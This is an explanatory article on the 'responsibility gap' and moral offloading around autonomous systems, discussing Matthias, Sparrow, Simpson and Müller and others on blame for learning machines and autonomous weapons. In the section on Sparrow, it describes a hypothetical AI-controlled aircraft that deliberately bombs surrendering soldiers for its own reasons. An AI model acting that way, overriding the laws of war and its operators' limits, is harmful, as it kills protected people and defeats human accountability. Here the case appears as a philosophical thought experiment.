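# The responsibility gap and moral offloading in autonomous systems, in war and beyond it

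## What is a responsibility gap, and how does it differ from moral offloading?

A responsibility gap arises when a harm seems to call for blame but no person or machine can fairly be blamed. Philosophers use the term mostly for harms involving autonomous systems, such as weapons, cars, diagnostic programs and other machines that select and carry out actions without a person approving each one. Moral offloading, which often occurs in the same settings, happens when people feel or act as if a machine, rather than they themselves, were responsible for a decision they had a part in. The two are easy to confuse because in both cases an observer sees that a machine has done harm and nobody has taken responsibility.

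Andreas Matthias (2004) named the gap in *The responsibility gap*, where he argued that makers and operators cannot fairly be blamed for what a learning machine does because they lack sufficient control over it. In *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2016) used "moral offloading" to describe the risk that people stop feeling responsible for the casualties of war once an algorithm plans the operations.

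### What "responsible" can mean

Much of the confusion in this area comes from the word "responsible", which has at least five meanings. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, a 2025 chapter in a Cambridge University Press handbook, distinguishes several of them with the example of a scientist carrying a glass tube of poison through a laboratory. A fly gets into her eye, she stumbles, the tube breaks and her colleagues die. She is only causally responsible for the deaths, meaning that she played a part in bringing them about.

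Now suppose that she belongs to a terrorist group and drops the tube on purpose. This time she is also morally responsible, meaning she is a fair target of blame. Similarly, someone who saves her colleagues is a fair target of praise. A person can be a fair target of blame without suffering any consequences, since the wrong may be too small to deserve punishment, or people may decide to let it go.

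Before any tube breaks, the scientist has a duty to check the glass for cracks and make sure someone has sealed the room properly. This forward-looking responsibility comes with her job. If she neglects it and people die, she can be blamed for the neglect, even if the fly broke the tube.

She may also be answerable, meaning that others can rightly ask her to explain and justify what happened. If an inspector asks why she carried the poison by hand, she owes him an answer, even if it clears her completely. For Matthias, calling a person responsible means either that she should be able to explain her intentions and beliefs, or that resentment, gratitude, censure or praise would be a fitting response to her.

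Liability, finally, is a legal duty to pay or be punished for a harm, and it may or may not require fault. The company that owns the laboratory might owe the families compensation even if none of its managers did anything wrong. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, but they are better kept apart here because a court can decide who pays without deciding who, if anyone, is to blame.

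Other writers divide responsibility differently. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, summarising a paper by Jan-Hendrik Heinrichs, lists accountability, liability, and praise- and blameworthiness. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* follows the philosopher Hans Jonas and ties "moral responsibility" to the kind of punishment found in criminal law, which is closer to what most people would call a legal matter.

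The responsibility gap is a gap in moral responsibility, specifically in blame. Nobody in the debate denies that people cause what autonomous systems do, in the broad sense that people build them and switch them on. A gap also doesn't release developers from their duties. If anything, as the Cambridge chapter points out, developers have more to think about in advance when a machine's decisions are hard to predict.

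### When blame is fair

The discussion below relies mainly on two conditions for responsibility. The control condition says that people are responsible only for what they had enough control over, so it makes no sense to blame someone for an accident she could not have avoided. The knowledge condition says that people are responsible only for what they knew or should have known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists both among the conditions that most accounts share, along with the freedom to choose, which someone acting under coercion lacks.

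Philosophers disagree about how much control a person needs to be responsible, and much of the dispute over machines is about this question. What a person "should have known" is just as unclear. A driver who runs a red light can't use ignorance of the rule as an excuse, because drivers have a duty to learn the rules. But what people should know depends on what others have already found out. The encyclopedia describes a programmer who released a computer worm, a program that copies itself, when worms were new. It spread much faster than he had expected. Nobody would accept that excuse today, but it is harder to say whether he was negligent at the time. The same question arises with every unfamiliar kind of machine.

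Neither condition has to hold at the moment of the harm. A drunk driver who hits a pedestrian may have had no real control at that moment, perhaps because he never saw her or braked too late, but almost everyone still holds him responsible. The usual explanation is tracing, which grounds responsibility for a later event in an earlier choice. The driver chose to drink when he could have done otherwise, and he knew that he would be driving and that drunk drivers hit pedestrians. If someone had secretly put vodka in his orange juice, he would not have made that choice, and the blame would fall on whoever spiked the drink.

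The Cambridge chapter has a similar case. A woman who knows she has epilepsy drives anyway, has a seizure at the wheel and badly injures a cyclist. She could not have known that a seizure would come within minutes, but she knew that one might come and what it might do, and that seems to be enough to make her responsible. The chapter uses her case to argue that a lack of control does not remove responsibility. A defender of the control condition can reply that she had control when she decided to drive. Both sides agree that she is responsible, and both would presumably change their minds if the seizure were her first. For machines, the matching question is whether deciding to build, buy or switch on a system can make someone responsible for what it later does, in the way that taking the first drink makes the drunk driver responsible for what follows.

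### What makes a machine autonomous

"Autonomous" can be a confusing word because moral philosophers and engineers use it differently. In philosophy, an autonomous person weighs reasons and acts on thoughts and motives of her own. In computer science, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the word tends to mean only that a robot or program can carry out complex tasks in unpredictable surroundings, for a long time, without a human in the loop. A robot vacuum cleaner is autonomous only in the engineering sense.

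Military usage of "autonomous" is equally thin, requiring neither understanding nor will. A 2012 US Department of Defense directive, quoted by Horowitz, defined an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. A semiautonomous weapon engages only the targets that a human operator has selected.

A conventional program follows rules that a programmer wrote. A neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, instead learns its behaviour through training. It consists of many simple connected units, and its behaviour depends on the numerical strength of the connections. During training, a procedure repeatedly adjusts those numbers to bring the network's output closer to what its trainers want. The finished network contains no list of what it has learned, so its trainers find out what it will do largely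 by testing it. Some systems stop changing when training ends, but others, like the lift controllers that Matthias describes, keep adjusting by trial and error while in use, so their test results go out of date.

None of this amounts to free will, because adjusting numbers to reduce an error is a calculation, however long. It matters for responsibility because people find it hard to predict or correct the result. Matthias sets aside the dispute about determinism for a related reason. Society still has to decide whom to hold responsible, however that dispute is resolved.

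*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that we cannot blame the machine itself, at least for now, because there is no point in blaming something that blame cannot affect. Even a capacity for pain would not be enough. Dogs feel pain, but nobody holds a dog responsible when its tail knocks over a vase. The chapter leaves open whether some future machine might qualify, but the rest of the debate rests on the assumption that present machines do not, since there would be no responsibility gap if they did.

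### A claim about fairness and a claim about people

A responsibility gap exists when nobody can fairly be blamed for a harm, however carefully we examine everyone's conduct. This is a stronger claim than saying that the culprit is hard to find. Someone who steps in chewing gum will probably never learn who dropped it, but there is no responsibility gap, because whoever dropped it is to blame.

It is also stronger than the problem of many hands, which is the difficulty of finding a responsible individual when many people each contributed a little to a harm. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge in March 1987, nearly 200 people died. A crewman had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the ship was unstable to begin with. There was plenty of blame, though it was very hard to divide. In a true gap, nobody is to blame, and further investigation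 would not find anyone who is.

Moral offloading, by contrast, is a claim about what people feel and do. One reason to expect it, according to the Stanford encyclopedia, is that computers let people act at a distance on others they may never meet, which can weaken their sense of responsibility. Whether it does so in a given setting is an empirical question. In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, for example, the legal scholars Tontrup and Sprigman had participants divide $10 between themselves and another person to test whether people believe they can "offload" some of their responsibility by letting an AI act for them. Such an experiment can show that people feel less responsible but not that they are less responsible, just as a survey of drunk drivers could not settle whether they are to blame.

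"Moral offloading" is not a settled term. "Moral outsourcing" means much the same thing, and Malik (2023), in *Moral Outsourcing from Humans to Machines*, uses it for the habit of blaming machines for human decisions. The economists Hüholt and Szech use the term "responsibility shifting". The philosopher Edward Harcourt (2026), in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, warns that criticism of AI can itself become a more respectable form of the habit, when it obscures people's own responsibility for the values and behaviour that the systems embody.

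"Outsourcing" can mislead because it has a second meaning. *Would you hand over a moral decision to a machine?*, a post on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, uses it for handing over the moral decision itself. The writer leaves many ethical questions to better-informed people, checks their reasoning from time to time, and does not think that ignoring such questions would absolve anyone. This is delegation without moral offloading, since a person can let someone or something else work out the answer and still regard the outcome as her own.

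### One missed cancer, told four ways

Suppose a hospital uses software to screen scans for cancer. The software marks a patient's scan as clear, a doctor confirms the result, and a year later it turns out that the cancer was there all along. Whether this is a responsibility gap depends on what the doctor, the developers and the hospital could have known and done, while moral offloading depends on how the doctor regards her own part.

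In the versions without a gap, the tumour was visible on the scan and the doctor had time to look. In the versions with a gap, no human could have seen the tumour, the developers had tested the software carefully, and the hospital had no reason to expect this kind of failure.

| | The doctor offloads | The doctor does not offload |
|---|---|---|
| **No gap** | She could have checked the scan but confirmed the result without looking. She says that the system decided. | She gave the scan a glance when she should have studied it. She says that she missed the cancer. |
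| **Gap** | She studied the scan and could not have caught the error. She says that the system decided and that the result had nothing to do with her. | She studied the scan and could not have caught the error. She feels responsible all the same. |

The doctor who never looked is to blame, even if she says the software was making the decision. But it may matter a good deal when she came to believe that. If she already believed it when she sat down to work, the belief may be why she did not look, and so part of why the patient went untreated. If she came to believe it only after the complaint arrived, it is an excuse and did not harm anyone's health.

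The careful doctor who feels responsible has the opposite problem. Her feeling is decent, and perhaps even useful if it keeps her attentive, but it does not make her blameworthy. A hospital that responded by urging its staff to take more ownership of their decisions would be trying to correct moral offloading that had not occurred, and the staff would still miss the next undetectable tumour.

Of the four, the careful doctor who shrugs would appeal least to most people. She is right that she is not to blame, but she is wrong to pass the blame to the software, which cannot be blamed either. She is also wrong that the result had nothing to do with her, because she confirmed it. The patient can rightly ask her what she looked at and why she was satisfied, so she remains answerable even where nobody is to blame.

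A critic might reject the bottom row of the table in two ways. The better one is tracing, which looks for blame in an earlier decision. If the hospital's managers knew that the software would miss a certain number of cancers that no doctor could catch, and bought it anyway because it was cheap, the blame may trace back to the purchase. The gap then closes even though the doctor did nothing wrong. The critic could also say that an undetectable tumour is bad luck, like a lightning strike, and that nobody is to blame for it. But unlike someone struck by lightning, the patient was told on the hospital's authority that she was healthy, so she will feel that somebody has wronged her.

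## Why does Matthias think learning machines leave no one responsible?

Much of Matthias's 2004 paper is about how people build software. He argues that each new way of building it has reduced the programmer's control, and her responsibility along with it.

### Ordinary machines

The manufacturer of an ordinary machine transfers control, and with it responsibility, to the operator through the operating manual. The manual describes how the machine will respond to whatever the operator does. An operator who has read it can predict what the machine will do, so she accepts responsibility for the results when she switches it on. If the machine does something the manual doesn't describe, the manufacturer is responsible.

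Sometimes common knowledge takes the place of a manual. Everyone knows how a candle works, so a man who burns down his house with one is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles aren't supposed to do that.

In other cases, Matthias accepts that nobody is responsible, even when no learning machine is involved. He imagines a NASA technician steering a vehicle on Mars by remote control. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, a sandstorm hides the ground, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody would blame the technician, and there is no one else to blame. Society treats the loss as an accident and spreads the cost through taxes or insurance.

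### Four machines that learn

Matthias then describes four learning machines, none of them a weapon. The paper's only military example is a passing mention of missile targeting systems.

Matthias then changes the Mars example so that the vehicle steers itself. It stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, estimates how difficult each stretch was to cross, and avoids ground that looks like the difficult stretches. It still falls into a hole. The operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can say that his method was sound and that the vehicle acted on experience it had gathered on Mars, which was not in the program he wrote.

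In an office tower, lifts that adapt to the traffic leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. He misses a meeting, and it costs a lot of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times across the building will eventually reach their minimum, but that proof doesn't rule out a long wait for one person on one morning.

The medical example is a program that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy images. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer by having it classify doubtful cells as cancerous. This causes more false alarms, which can bring patients great distress and expense. A senior pathologist could check each result, but the program is meant for places that don't have one. Matthias thinks the programmer is not responsible for the false alarms if everyone knew the program's limitations beforehand.

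Matthias's last example is AIBO, a robot dog that Sony began selling in 1999. He imagines an advanced version that adjusts its own walk, learns to gallop because galloping saves battery power, and runs into a small child. He asks whether the manufacturer is responsible, or the parents who switched it on, or nobody.

Some of these cases are more persuasive than others. Few people would look for someone to blame because an executive was late, but they would if a child were injured. Yet Sony could have foreseen that a robot dog free to change its walk might start to run, and could have limited its speed. Matthias doesn't discuss that option.

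### How the programmer loses control

In a conventional program, the programmer writes every instruction. She can explain how the program works, and someone else can check her explanation. Any errors are hers, and she can find and fix them.

Symbolic systems slightly reduce the programmer's control. An expert system for diagnosing engine faults, for example, contains facts and rules, and the program searches through them to reach a conclusion. The programmer may not know what route it will take, but Matthias doesn't consider this a big problem, because the programmer can still read the rules and correct a bad one.

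A neural network has no rules for a programmer to read, so she must rely on testing. Matthias compares this to the exams and psychological tests that people use because they can't look inside each other's heads.

Testing helps less with reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions while in use and adjusts itself according to the results. For example, lifts that learn this way should learn to wait on the 34th floor during a week-long conference there, and to stop waiting there when it ends. They can learn this only by trial and error, so their maker has to allow some errors.

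Genetic algorithms imitate evolution. To find a way through a maze, for instance, the computer generates many random sequences of left and right turns, throws out those that keep hitting walls, and recombines the rest. Genetic programming evolves programs in the same way, so the product runs on code that no human wrote.

Finally, an agent, such as a space vehicle or a program that indexes the web, acts where its programmer can't see it. If it goes wrong, she may not find out until much later.

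Matthias presents all this as a steady progression in which the programmer turns from a coder into a "creator of software organisms", but these are several separate ways of losing control, and a machine can involve one without the others. For example, a web indexer operates out of its programmer's sight even if all its code is written by hand, and a neural network is unreadable even if it never leaves the laboratory.

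### The argument step by step

*Learning robots and human responsibility* (Marino and Tamburrini, 2006) reduces the argument to four steps: nobody can predict what a learning robot will do; therefore, nobody fully controls it; responsibility requires control; and nobody else is available to take responsibility. A longer version adds the claims Matthias uses to preempt the obvious replies.

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it, which means knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose among alternatives.
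2. What a learning machine does depends partly on what it picks up in use, so its maker cannot predict or control its particular actions.
3. A machine that learns in use has to try things out, so some errors are a condition of its learning, and better engineering would not remove them.
4. Often nobody can supervise the machine, because it has information that people lack, works too fast for them, or stands in for an expert whom nobody can supply.
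5. So there is a growing class of machine actions over which neither makers nor operators have enough control to be responsible.
6. Nobody else is responsible for those actions either.
7. Society will not give such machines up, because simpler machines cannot do the same work.
8. So society faces a responsibility gap that it cannot escape by doing without the machines.

We can't simply accuse the maker of sloppy work if errors are unavoidable, or the operator of failing to watch if supervision is impossible. The claim that society won't give the machines up also protects whoever decided to use them. If a safe alternative existed, we would naturally look for blame in that decision. In a footnote, Matthias concedes that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without properly advertising the dangers, but he calls this "a different point" and adds that there may have been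 no safe system to choose instead.

Matthias offers little evidence that society could not do without these machines, beyond saying that most citizens would not accept leaving the machines' tasks undone. That is plausible for cancer diagnosis in a district with no pathologist, but much less so for a robot dog.

### Can a known error rate make someone responsible?

The most doubtful step in the argument is from "she could not have predicted this act" to "she is not responsible for it". Suppose a screening program misses 2 in every 100 cancers, its makers and buyers know this, and hospitals use it on 10,000 patients who have cancer. The expected number of missed cancers is 10,000 × 0.02 = 200. If the misses are independent, the standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14, so the total has roughly a 95% chance of falling between 172 and 228. The buyers therefore know in advance that the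 program will miss about 200 cancers, even though nobody can say which patients will be affected.

Matthias says in a footnote that even a statistic showing that 97% of lifts operate within 1% of their optimal performance would be no guarantee against errors, "and therefore not a useful answer to the responsibility question".

He is right that it is no guarantee, but it's unclear why responsibility should require one. We blame a drunk driver even though he could not have known which pedestrian he would hit. In the screening example, the error rate makes some errors almost certain, so the buyers have more to answer for than if they had expected none.

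Matthias's argument is also in tension with his own claim that errors are unavoidable. He says that the creator of a system that learns in use "must explicitly permit them". Someone who knowingly permits errors can expect some to happen, even if she doesn't know when they will happen or whom they will hurt. Matthias never explains why that missing knowledge should clear her of all responsibility.

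Still, knowing about a risk doesn't automatically make someone blameworthy for taking it. If doctors working alone would have missed 400 cancers (4 in 100), the program prevents 200 misses, and buying it looks like the right decision. If doctors would have missed only 100 and the hospitals bought the program to save money, the purchase caused another 100 misses. The managers are to blame for those, even if no one can tell which patients were affected.

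Harder cases arise even when the program is better overall. Suppose it misses 200 cancers where doctors would have missed 400, but doctors would have caught 50 of those 200. Those 50 patients are worse off because of the decision to use the program, even though it was right on the whole. They can reasonably ask the hospitals to explain the decision, and perhaps to compensate them, but it is hard to see whom they could fairly blame. If a known error rate leaves any responsibility gap, it is in cases like these, and that gap is much smaller than the one Matthias describes.

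Simpson and Müller (2015) point out in *Just War and Robots' Killings* that medicines raise the same problem. They use the term "tolerance level" for how reliable a system ought to be, given its value, the cost of making it more reliable, and who would suffer if it failed. Suppose the tolerance level for the malaria drug mefloquine is hallucinations in no more than 1 in 1,000 patients. Only figures for everyone who takes the drug, rather than one patient's hallucinations, can show whether it meets that standard. Simpson and Müller think the company is responsible for the hallucinations, because it sells something it knows can cause serious harm, but they think it need not be blameworthy. Responsibility in this sense is closer to what most people would call answerability, and Simpson and Müller accept that it leaves a gap in blame.

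People who choose a machine knowing its error rate are answerable for its errors, and blameworthy if the choice was a bad one. But the rate may be unknown.

Marino and Tamburrini explain why using a mathematical theory called "probably approximately correct" learning. For some tasks, the theory can show that a system trained on enough examples will, with probability at least 1 − δ, have an error rate of at most ε, where the designer can make δ and ε as small as she likes. But the result depends on assumptions that real tasks often don't meet, such as correctly labelled training examples. It also doesn't limit how bad the remaining errors can be. In a system that controls lifts, a 2% error rate is acceptable if the errors make lifts slow, but not if they make them fall.

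Developers usually test a system on examples that they kept out of its training, and assume that these are typical of the cases it will handle in use. Santoro, Marino and Tamburrini (2008), in *Learning robots interacting with humans*, emphasise that this assumption is a conjecture, as are others about the system's surroundings. A program that missed 2 in 100 cancers in a city hospital might miss 5 in 100 in a rural clinic that prepares its slides differently. Nobody would have known the second figure in advance, but a clinic can count its misses, and it is to blame if it sees the number rising and carries on regardless.

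An error rate also covers only the kinds of error that someone thought to count. *Bridging the Gap Between Tort Law and Unforeseeable AI Errors*, a paper on the law of compensation for harm, argues that many of the difficulties in applying this law to AI arise because AI makes unusual and even unforeseeable errors. Matthias's argument is strongest for errors of this kind. If developers know a program's error rate, not knowing which patient it will miss is a poor excuse. Failing to imagine a whole type of error is a much better one, provided that they looked for such errors with reasonable care.

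### Moral and legal responsibility

Because Matthias treats moral and legal responsibility together, he concludes that makers can be neither morally responsible nor liable. But the law often holds people liable for things they did not control. Marino and Tamburrini give parents, pet owners and factory owners as examples, and cite the maxim *ubi commoda ibi incommoda* (roughly, whoever takes the benefits should also bear the burdens). They conclude that traditional concepts can handle learning robots and that there is no gap.

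This answers the legal half of the argument well but not the moral half, and Marino and Tamburrini themselves say that the alleged gap concerns only moral responsibility. Matthias could easily have separated the two, because he notes that we can ask who is morally responsible for the lift's failure even where nobody may be legally liable, as in German law.

Once we set liability aside, Matthias still has to explain how the galloping robot dog differs from the vehicle lost in the sandstorm. If nobody is responsible for either, society could treat both as accidents and share the cost. He worries that such cases are becoming more common, but they could still be accidents however common they become. A better explanation is that people chose to make a robot dog that changes its own behaviour and to let it run around near children, whereas nobody chose the sandstorm. That explains why the injury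 seems to call for blame, but it also suggests that the people who made those choices are to blame, which counts against Matthias's claim that no one is responsible.

### Do his premises fit present AI models?

Matthias's claim that nobody can read what a neural network has learned still largely holds. Researchers can now interpret parts of a large model, but they can't check it the way a programmer checks a list of rules, so they still rely heavily on testing. Lack of supervision also remains a problem when software works faster than people can follow or runs where nobody is watching. Genetic programming has mattered less than he expected, but language models now write a lot of code, which raises the same worry about programs no human wrote.

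The claim that machines must make errors to learn on the job fits much less well. Developers often fix a model's weights, the numerical strengths of its connections, before they release it, so they can test the version people will use, compare it with earlier versions, and withdraw it if it fails. The model will still make errors, but its developers can't defend them as necessary for it to learn in use. They therefore have a harder time denying responsibility than the maker of the adaptive lifts did.

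A model's behaviour can still vary when its weights are fixed, because it also depends on what users type, what documents the model reads, and what notes were saved from earlier sessions. Many models also choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. A developer may have tested the model thoroughly and still never have tried the combination of inputs that led to the harm. Matthias's point about the influence of the surroundings therefore still applies to models whose weights no longer change.

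Matthias thinks the problem has become worse. In The Irish Times' *This philosopher foresaw the biggest problem with AI* (2023), he says the gap is "widening into a responsibility abyss", partly because people have let more unpredictable AI into their lives. But he also says AI is not the main problem, and complains about Apple's €13 billion tax dispute and about chemical companies that have held off regulation. These are odd examples of a responsibility gap, because in 2004 he argued that nobody had enough control to be responsible, whereas here he thinks he knows who is responsible and objects that they get away with it.

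## Why does Sparrow think autonomous weapons cannot be used justly?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow was writing about AIBO, the robot dog in Matthias's example, when he noticed how much robotics research the military was funding. In *Ethical and legal aspects of unmanned systems*, Sparrow (2010) recalls that he turned to weapons partly because he saw a real danger and partly to explore how moral responsibility relates to having a body.

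Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asks whom we should blame when an autonomous weapon does something that would be a war crime if a human soldier did it. Like Matthias, he finds nobody to blame. Matthias thinks society will not give up its learning machines, but Sparrow concludes that it would be wrong to send such weapons to war.

### The rule behind the argument

Just war theory, the main tradition of thought about when war is morally permissible, has separate rules for going to war (*jus ad bellum*) and for fighting it (*jus in bello*). Under the rules for fighting, soldiers may attack enemy combatants but not civilians. They may not use more force than the objective requires, or attack a military target if the expected harm to civilians is out of proportion to the military advantage. They also may not attack anyone who has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight.

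Sparrow adds that in a just war, we must be able to fairly hold someone responsible for each death. This requirement covers enemy soldiers as well as civilians, so it applies even to killings that break no other rule. He defends it partly as a matter of respect. He thinks we treat our enemies like vermin if nobody takes responsibility for killing them, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He also argues, on practical grounds, that courts cannot prosecute war crimes if nobody is responsible for them.

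The relatives' claim supports the rule less than it seems to. They are asking for an explanation, and someone answerable could give them one without being to blame.

Sparrow also allows exceptions to the rule, since he accepts that accidents happen in war and objects only to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible. He suggests that this lack of responsibility is part of what is wrong with anti-personnel mines and weapons of mass destruction. But he admits in a footnote that we usually hold whoever used weapons of mass destruction, or ordered their use, responsible for the deaths, because that person could expect civilians to die. This admission matters because it means that someone can be responsible for deaths without having chosen the victims.

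### The aircraft that bombs surrendering soldiers

Sparrow imagines a pilotless aircraft, controlled by AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The aircraft does this deliberately, not because it has malfunctioned or mistaken them for a threat. Its reason might be to save the resources needed to guard prisoners, to frighten other troops, or to avenge robots that the enemy destroyed. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge.

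No weapon of 2007 could do anything like this. Sparrow's real examples include LOCAAS, a munition the US Air Force was developing to search 33 square miles for targets such as armoured vehicles. He thinks that weapons which only find or follow a target without immediate human control raise no new ethical questions. His argument is about later machines that would act on something like their own beliefs and desires.

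In another footnote, Sparrow allows that the aircraft's "reasons" may be an observer's interpretation of a calculation rather than thoughts. The calculation would weigh objectives its programmers gave it, such as preserving friendly forces or damaging enemy morale. But this makes it easier to find someone to blame. A team that programs a bomber to damage enemy morale without forbidding it to bomb prisoners has been negligent, and Sparrow agrees that negligent designers are responsible. His example therefore works only if the designers took every reasonable precaution and the aircraft bombed the soldiers anyway.

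### Programmer, commander or machine?

Sparrow gives two reasons not to hold a careful programmer responsible. First, the makers may have warned the buyers that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case whoever sends it into battle takes on the responsibility. Second, and more importantly, he thinks, as Matthias does, that programmers lose control of a machine that learns from experience. He compares blaming them for its choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

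The comparison with parents is not very convincing. A machine's makers design it and choose when to sell it, and parents have no such control over their children. And when grown children commit a crime, we excuse the parents partly because we can blame the children, whereas Sparrow thinks we can't blame the machine. Leveringhaus (2018), in *What's So Bad About Killer Robots?*, instead regards killer robots as carrying out targeting decisions that their human programmers made.

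Armies prefer to hold the commander responsible, as we do with artillery. An officer who orders a long-range bombardment knows that some shells may miss, and if they kill the wrong people, she is responsible for the decision to fire. Sparrow accepts that the same may be true of an officer who launches a robot, if "autonomous" only means "hard to predict".

Sparrow says autonomous weapons differ from other weapons because they choose their own targets, and an officer's orders influence that choice without determining it. The more the choice belongs to the machine, the less fair it is to blame the officer. He doesn't think autonomy is just unpredictability. If it were, a more autonomous weapon would be less reliable, but makers advertise the opposite, and armies want smart weapons because they expect them to hit the right targets more often than shells do. Sparrow concedes that it remains "somewhat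 mysterious" what it means to say that a machine *could* attack a different target.

The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow holds that a responsible agent must be a fit target for punishment, and that punishment has to make the offender suffer. We could dock a robot's wages, lock it up or give it electric shocks, but this would be punishment only if its suffering mattered morally, so that we would feel we had seriously wronged the robot if we later found it innocent. Hearing that a robot was "suffering" because its gears had not been oiled would hardly satisfy a victim's grieving relative.

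Sparrow doubts that any machine will ever meet this standard. If one did, there would be little point in sending it to war in a soldier's place. Armies want robots so that their soldiers don't have to die, but we ought to mourn the death of a robot like this too. Few of his critics object to this part of the argument, since hardly anyone wants to blame the machines.

### Child soldiers

Sparrow uses child soldiers to explain how a machine could choose enough to clear its commander of responsibility but not enough to be responsible itself. Commanders don't fully control child soldiers, who make many decisions of their own but don't understand the moral meaning of what they do well enough to deserve punishment. This gap in responsibility has little to do with reliability, because a child assassin might be more likely to kill the right person than a bomb dropped from a great height. Sparrow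 says that when armies of children fought in Angola and Liberia, civilians died without anyone being responsible.

He expects sophisticated weapons to enter this middle ground and stay there for the foreseeable future, and he doubts that armies will keep requiring a human to approve each attack. If we then hold nobody responsible for the bombing of the surrendering soldiers, we are unfair to the soldiers, but if we hold the commander responsible, we may punish her for something she could not control.

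Simpson and Müller reply with the real case of Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in Uganda and neighbouring countries for decades. They think Kony and the adults who helped him are clearly responsible for the killings those children carried out. Kony may be a special case because he wanted unjust killings, but they think the same holds for legitimate tasks. Someone who gives a learner the car keys and lets her drive off alone is negligent, and is responsible if she crashes, even if she was almost ready for her test.

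They accept that children sometimes do terrible things for which nobody is fully responsible. Their example is the 1993 murder of the toddler James Bulger by two ten-year-old boys, whose parents, they assume, could not have foreseen it. That case obviously differs, since nobody had armed the boys and sent them to kill.

Sparrow could answer that Kony is to blame for recruiting the children but not for each killing. But Kony recruited them to kill, so it is hard to see why we should separate the two. A more serious problem with comparing robots to child soldiers is that arming a child is always wrong, so we can always trace the killings to a bad decision. Sending a robot to war may not be a bad decision if the robot has passed every test and attacks civilians less often than human soldiers do. If it isn't, we have no bad decision to trace an unexpected atrocity back to.

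### Does every death need someone to blame?

Simpson and Müller deny that there must be someone to blame when an autonomous weapon kills a civilian. Suppose that the best robot anyone can build attacks one civilian for every 100 combatants. If the engineers built it properly, the authorities tested it, and the commander used it within its limits, there may be nobody to blame for the civilian's death, even though it is tragic. They think the important question is whether the weapon distributes the risk of death fairly.

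Simpson and Müller use an example from the philosopher James Lenman to show that a lower death toll isn't enough to make the distribution fair. In the example, each of 20 million people has a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, and a government can choose among several ways to reduce the danger. Simpson and Müller added the last policy in the table themselves.

| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
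|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for all 20 million | 40 |
| Protect everyone equally | 1 in 1 million for all 20 million | 20 |
| Protect most people at the expense of a few | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for the other 1 million | 1 + 10 = 11 |
| Protect everyone, but some more than others | None for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

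Protecting most people by putting a few in greater danger saves more lives than protecting everyone equally, but it makes a million people five times as likely to die as before. Protecting some people more than others is much easier to defend, because nobody ends up in greater danger than before.

Simpson and Müller argue that an army that uses robots removes the risk to its own soldiers, and may also reduce the risk to civilians on the other side. They think using robots is just only if those civilians' risk of unjust death is lower than it would be from an all-human army, and as low as the technology allows.

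This is a good answer to the charge that robots are unfair to civilians, if the war would have happened anyway. But if a government goes to war only because robots spare its own soldiers, the alternative for the civilians was peace, so *r*₁ is the wrong comparison. Simpson and Müller admit that robots might make war too likely, and call this a serious objection.

Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, also objects to judging robots by the standard of human soldiers. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants can't excuse himself by saying that other soldiers usually kill three. Sparrow suggests that the standard should be perfection where civilians are concerned. That seems right for an individual soldier, who could have been more careful. But a government deciding whether to send soldiers or robots knows that neither will be perfect, and it would need a strong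 reason to send whichever was likely to kill more civilians.

### Accepting blame in advance

Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible, but think a person could volunteer for this role. They propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of high standing accepts responsibility in advance for whatever the robots do, even if nothing else connects her to their actions. In return, she gets the prestige of the office.

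The office-holder's agreement to take the blame would make it less unfair to punish her, but it wouldn't make her blameworthy. A man who offers to serve his brother's prison sentence does not become guilty of his brother's crime. The blank check can make her liable, and it can make her answerable, so that relatives know whom to ask. If she is also to blame, it is for recklessly signing it.

An army might also be unwilling to hold her to her promise. Chomanski (2023), in *A Moral Bind?*, raises this problem for a similar proposal by Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard, which covers only non-lethal systems. He thinks Champagne and Tonkens face much the same problem. In August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed an aid worker and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon called it a tragic mistake, but an investigation found no violation of law and nobody was punished.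 Chomanski blames the incentives, because US commanders decide whether a case goes to trial even when their own conduct might come into question, as Amnesty International has pointed out.

Chomanski worries that people would become too cautious if an army did hold them to account. He compares them to officials at the US Food and Drug Administration, who get blamed for approving a dangerous drug but not for delaying a useful one. One former official recalled that his team was ready to approve a new kind of insulin after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. His supervisor agreed that it was safe and effective, but refused to sign because of how it would look if anything went wrong. An officer who had signed a blank check might also refuse to use a robot that would save lives.

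These are problems with enforcing responsibility, and they would arise even if there were always someone to blame. Human beings carried out the Kabul strike, for example. But these problems weaken Sparrow's practical argument for his rule. If armies rarely punish their own people anyway, having nobody to prosecute for a robot's crimes would matter less than he supposes.

### What should the commander have known?

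In *The Soldier's Share*, Schieman argues that military ethics can already deal with autonomous weapons through command responsibility, the principle that commanders can be responsible for their subordinates' crimes even if they did not order them. After the Second World War, the United States executed the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita for failing to prevent his troops' atrocities in the Philippines. Under the Yamashita standard, commanders are responsible for what they should have known as well as what they knew.

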